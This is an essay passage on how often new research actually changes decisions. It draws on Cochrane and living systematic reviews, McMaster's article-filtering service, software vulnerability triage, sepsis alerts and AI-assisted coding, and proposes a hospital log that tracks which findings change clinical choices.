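The explanation stayed short throughout, growing from one finding to three. In 1992, a doctor needed to know only that aprotinin greatly reduces the need for transfusions. In 2007, the doctor also had to know that more patients seemed to die on it than on the alternatives, and in 2012, that patients having only bypass surgery might be an exception. But the advice had reversed and then partly reversed back, and a doctor who still relied on the 1992 explanation would have gone on giving the drug.

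Aprotinin also shows a weakness in counting changed conclusions. A review of aprotinin and transfusions could have been updated many times without changing its conclusion, because the answer to its question never changed. Reviews cover questions that somebody has already asked, and BART addressed a different one. Cochrane's reviewers do sometimes add outcomes or alter the question, and those cases supplied a good share of the changes that French and colleagues found. But a finding that raises a question no review covers doesn't appear in these figures. The true rate at which research changes decisions must therefore be higher than the rate for updated reviews, and nobody has measured by how much.

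### Reviews that stay open

A review that waits two years for an update is of little use if evidence arrives quickly. In 2014, researchers therefore began to propose *living* systematic reviews, in which reviewers keep searching for new studies and add them as they appear. The Covid pandemic tested these reviews severely because there were many trials and the questions were new.

*Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined all 25 living reviews of COVID‐19 research that Cochrane had published by June 2023. Living reviews are meant to be updated as new evidence appears, but researchers had never updated 13 of these. Of the 12 they had updated, six reported in the latest version that their conclusions had changed, two reported that their conclusions had not changed, and four didn't report either way.

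Six of the twelve updated reviews changed their conclusions, a far higher share than French and colleagues found for ordinary reviews. There is almost no evidence on a new disease at first, so early findings are more likely to change a review's conclusion. Some teams also planned to update only when they expected a different conclusion, which must also have raised the share. Counting all 25 reviews gives 24 percent, which is probably too low because an update might have changed the conclusions of some of the 13 that weren't updated.

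The reviewers couldn't keep up with new trials. De Silva and colleagues compared the trials in the 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still supposed to be living with a list kept for Australia's Covid guidelines. The reviewers had dealt with 118 trials, listed four more as awaiting assessment and left out 119 that seemed eligible. About 49 of the missing trials came out while a review was waiting for publication. The reviewers told readers about studies found after publication for only one review.

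The 119 unread trials don't prove that people needed much more explained to them than they got, because reading them might not have changed anything. Most of the review authors De Silva and colleagues interviewed admitted that their searches were out of date but believed their conclusions still held. One complained that no further updates were needed and "there is no way to show that". Others thought the treatments no longer mattered in practice. The interviewees might have been wrong, and they had an obvious reason to think well of their own reviews.

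A living review of electronic cigarettes as an aid to giving up smoking has done better. Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, describe how the team searches four databases on the first working day of each month and screens the results within a week. The researchers record every relevant paper in a running spreadsheet, and then decide among three possibilities:

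| What the month's search finds | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | Reports that it found nothing |
| New studies with no important effect on the conclusions | Reports the studies and extracts their data |
| New studies with an important effect on the conclusions | Also rewrites and republishes the whole review |

After 30 monthly searches, the team had published three full updates, about one for every ten searches, even though research on this topic was moving fast. The rule for a full update is also broad enough to include becoming more or less certain of a conclusion, or finding the first study of a new group, such as pregnant women. So a smoker deciding whether to try an e-cigarette may have had the same advice in all three updates, given with growing confidence.

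The team read every new paper and asked each month whether the conclusions would change, which limited the rewriting to three occasions. If it had tried to explain every new paper to its readers, the work would have grown with the literature.

### Twenty articles a year

The Health Information Research Unit at McMaster University in Canada has filtered medical journals for doctors since the 1990s, and its records show that few of the articles pass.

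McKibbon, Wilczynski and Haynes (2004), in *What do evidence-based secondary journals tell us*, report that in 2000 six trained staff read all 60,352 articles in 170 journals. About 4,100, or roughly 7 percent, met standards for sound methods and relevance to patients, though an article under several headings could count more than once. Practising clinicians then removed preliminary results, findings that doctors already knew and applied, and work on rare diseases. In the 20 most productive journals, a reader had to read 13 or 14 articles to find one that mattered directly to the care of any kind of patient. A specialist in internal medicine had to read far more. Cochrane's database, the best source, yielded one article important enough to summarise for every 40, and the journal *Neurology* yielded one for every 1,334.

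The unit's later service, McMaster PLUS, sorts articles by medical discipline. In one account, it started with about 50,000 articles a year, found about 2,500 sound enough to pass on, and ended with about 20 important ones for any given discipline, or one in every 2,500 it started with. A busy doctor can read 20 articles a year, which is less than one every two weeks.

According to *The McMaster Health Information Research Unit* (Lokker, McKibbon and colleagues, 2024), the service's software now searches about 125 journals every night, and a machine-learning model discards articles that don't meet the standards. The model keeps 99 percent of those that do and has cut the work of manual appraisal by 60 percent. Staff check the articles it keeps. About 6,000 clinicians around the world then score each article for relevance and newsworthiness on a seven-point scale, and doctors receive alerts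 about those that score at least four on both. Almost a million articles now enter PubMed, the main index of medical research, every year.

This service is the closest thing in medicine to explaining only what matters, and it has run for more than twenty years. It supports the view that each person can manage with a small part of a very large output. The total for everyone is larger. If each of the service's 63 disciplines had 20 important articles with no overlap, there would be 1,260, about half of the 2,500 that passed. Any overlap would make the total smaller.

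The filter relies on raters to predict, at publication, whether an article will be useful, and nobody records whether it later changed a prescription. The judgment may also come too early, since a genetic finding that had no use in 2017 could be a reason for treatment by 2022, once a matching drug existed. A general service leaves out work on rare diseases because it matters to so few patients, though it may be decisive for them. Raters who score articles one at a time will also miss pairs that matter only together.

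The number 20 also depends on the filter. If raters compare each article with others they have seen lately, a better year for research will raise their standards, and the number that pass may hardly change even if the amount worth knowing has doubled. To rule this out, the unit could mix old articles with new ones, remove the dates, and check whether raters score the old ones as their colleagues did ten years earlier.

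In a trial of the service, Haynes, Holland and colleagues (2006, *McMaster PLUS*) randomly gave some of 203 doctors in northern Ontario alerts about rated articles, while the others had only a guide to the literature. Among the doctors who got alerts, the share using the service each month rose by 57 percent relative to the second group. But they did not report finding it any more useful, and the trial did not measure whether they treated patients differently.

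### Software flaws

People who defend computer systems also face more findings than they can act on, but they learn fairly soon which ones mattered by seeing which flaws attackers use. An international programme called CVE gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number. It listed roughly 29,000 new flaws in 2023, 40,000 in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US government, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It added somewhat fewer than 200 flaws in 2023, a similar number in 2024 and about 245 in 2025.

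The number of published flaws grew by about two-thirds in two years, and the number added to CISA's catalogue grew by about a third. The additions equalled roughly half of one percent of the flaws published. Some were older flaws that attackers had only just begun to use, so this figure is not the share of any one year's flaws that attackers will ever exploit. The catalogue also has strict criteria, and researchers who watch network traffic for attacks have put the share of flaws ever exploited at between 2 and 7 percent.

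Defenders triage the flaws with a few simple tests. They first check whether they run the affected software, which usually removes most of the list. A severity score from 0 to 10 indicates how much damage an attack could do, and a separate forecasting system estimates the probability that somebody will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. US federal agencies must fix any flaw in CISA's catalogue by a set date, often about three weeks away. CISA also publishes a decision tree that assigns a level of urgency based on an organisation's answers to a handful of questions, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether they could automate the attack.

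Suppose 5 percent of the flaws published in 2025, or 2,400, affect software a company runs, and 4 percent of those are likely targets. The company then has 96 urgent flaws in the year, or about two a week, and can explain each decision by answering a few questions. More published flaws in software the company doesn't use would not change these decisions.

Security teams can still be wrong about which flaws matter. Nobody sees every attack, so some flaws outside the catalogue belong in it. Defenders may also rightly fix a flaw so quickly that nobody attacks it, and a count of exploited flaws leaves it out. Most importantly, the low share reflects how attackers have behaved so far. Turning a published flaw into a working attack has usually taken skill and time, so attackers have chosen the most profitable flaws. If AI makes that step quick and easy, flaws that were safe to leave for a month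 may become urgent, and the 4 percent in the example could become 40. The company would then have 960 urgent flaws a year, even if the number published stayed the same.

### Flagged patients and unreleased code

Well before the current generation of AI, hospitals already had warning systems that flagged more patients than staff could follow up. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of the stays, or nearly 7,000. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one who had sepsis or went on to develop it, and the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

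Most of the correct alerts also came too late to matter, or told doctors what they already suspected. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, or about one for every 38 alerts. Doctors who ignored most of the alerts were not necessarily missing important information. Newer models may do better, but their alerts should also be judged by whether doctors would have acted differently without them.

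The length of a backlog doesn't by itself show whether new results keep changing decisions. If software flags 50 scans a week for a second look and a clinic has time for 20, 1,560 patients will be waiting after a year. The queue would be the same length whether one of them needed different treatment or all of them did, because it measures only the clinic's shortage of staff.

The clinic could estimate how many of the 1,560 patients in the queue need a change in treatment by fully examining 100 of them, chosen at random. If the results changed treatment for 12, then about 12 percent of the queue, give or take six percentage points, would need a change. The wait would be harming those patients, roughly 190 people, or putting them at risk. If the results changed nobody's treatment, the clinic could be fairly confident that the share is below 3 percent.

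Software companies have a similar puzzle. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. At the top of that range, each release took about twice as much coding activity as before.

The gap of 150 percentage points between the growth in code and the growth in releases is consistent with three explanations. Little of the extra code may matter. The code may have been waiting for people to review and test it, as one would expect at the company where each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle. Or each release may contain more than it used to, in which case counting releases understates what changed. A release also isn't a decision, since a new version that nobody installs changes nothing for users, while a single security fix may require thousands of companies to act.

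Demirer and colleagues' result is good evidence that a large increase in machine output can produce a much smaller increase later in the process, but it's weak evidence about why. A company could learn more by randomly choosing some of its unreleased changes, paying extra reviewers to finish them, and counting how many were worth releasing.

### A log of decisions

Every record so far starts with findings and tracks their effects. A better one would start with decisions and list what changed them. Parts of such a record already exist. *Citation of updated and co-published Cochrane Methodology Reviews* reports that Cochrane marks each update to show whether the conclusions changed. Butler's team also keeps its monthly spreadsheet. But a changed conclusion may take years to reach a doctor, if it ever does. Researchers still cite a quarter of Cochrane reviews ten years after the last update.

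A hospital could choose 200 decisions that come up regularly, such as which of two drugs to give a patient with weak kidneys. For each one, the staff would write down the current choice and the findings that support it. Every month, a small panel would use an AI system to search for new results. The panel would record any choice that changed, the finding or combination of findings that changed it, and roughly how much patients gained. They would also note whether the finding answered a question they had already been asking, a distinction that would separate most of aprotinin's 64 trials from BART.

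If warnings came at the rate Shojania and colleagues found, and every warning led to a change, the log would record about 24 changes in the first year. Chance alone would move that number up or down by about five, so a doubling to 48 would stand out within a year. A 10% rise could take decades to detect with only 200 decisions, but a group of 50 hospitals with different lists could detect it much sooner.

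Suppose the number of relevant studies then grew tenfold:

| Changes a year among 200 decisions | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| 24 | New results mostly repeat what doctors know |
| 60 | Changes grow, but much more slowly than output |
| 240 | Changes grow in step with output |

With 240 changes a year, the average decision would change more than once a year, and doctors would spend a lot of their time learning why. If there were only 24 changes, doctors would have no more to learn than before, however many papers came out.

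If the panel read only what the search system ranked highest, it would record few changes simply because it had looked at few findings. It should therefore also read a random sample of what the system discarded, both singly and in batches, to have some chance of catching findings that matter together. The 200 decisions would also go out of date, so each year the hospital would have to list the decisions that didn't exist when the log began, such as whether to order a new genetic test, and count those separately. Otherwise the log would miss results that affect only new decisions, as would a review that never changes its question.

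A study of whether new results keep changing decisions would have to start early. Once doctors have changed their practice, they find it hard to recall what they would have done without a particular study. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have already begun to influence what mathematicians work on, and no one wrote down what those mathematicians had planned to do before.
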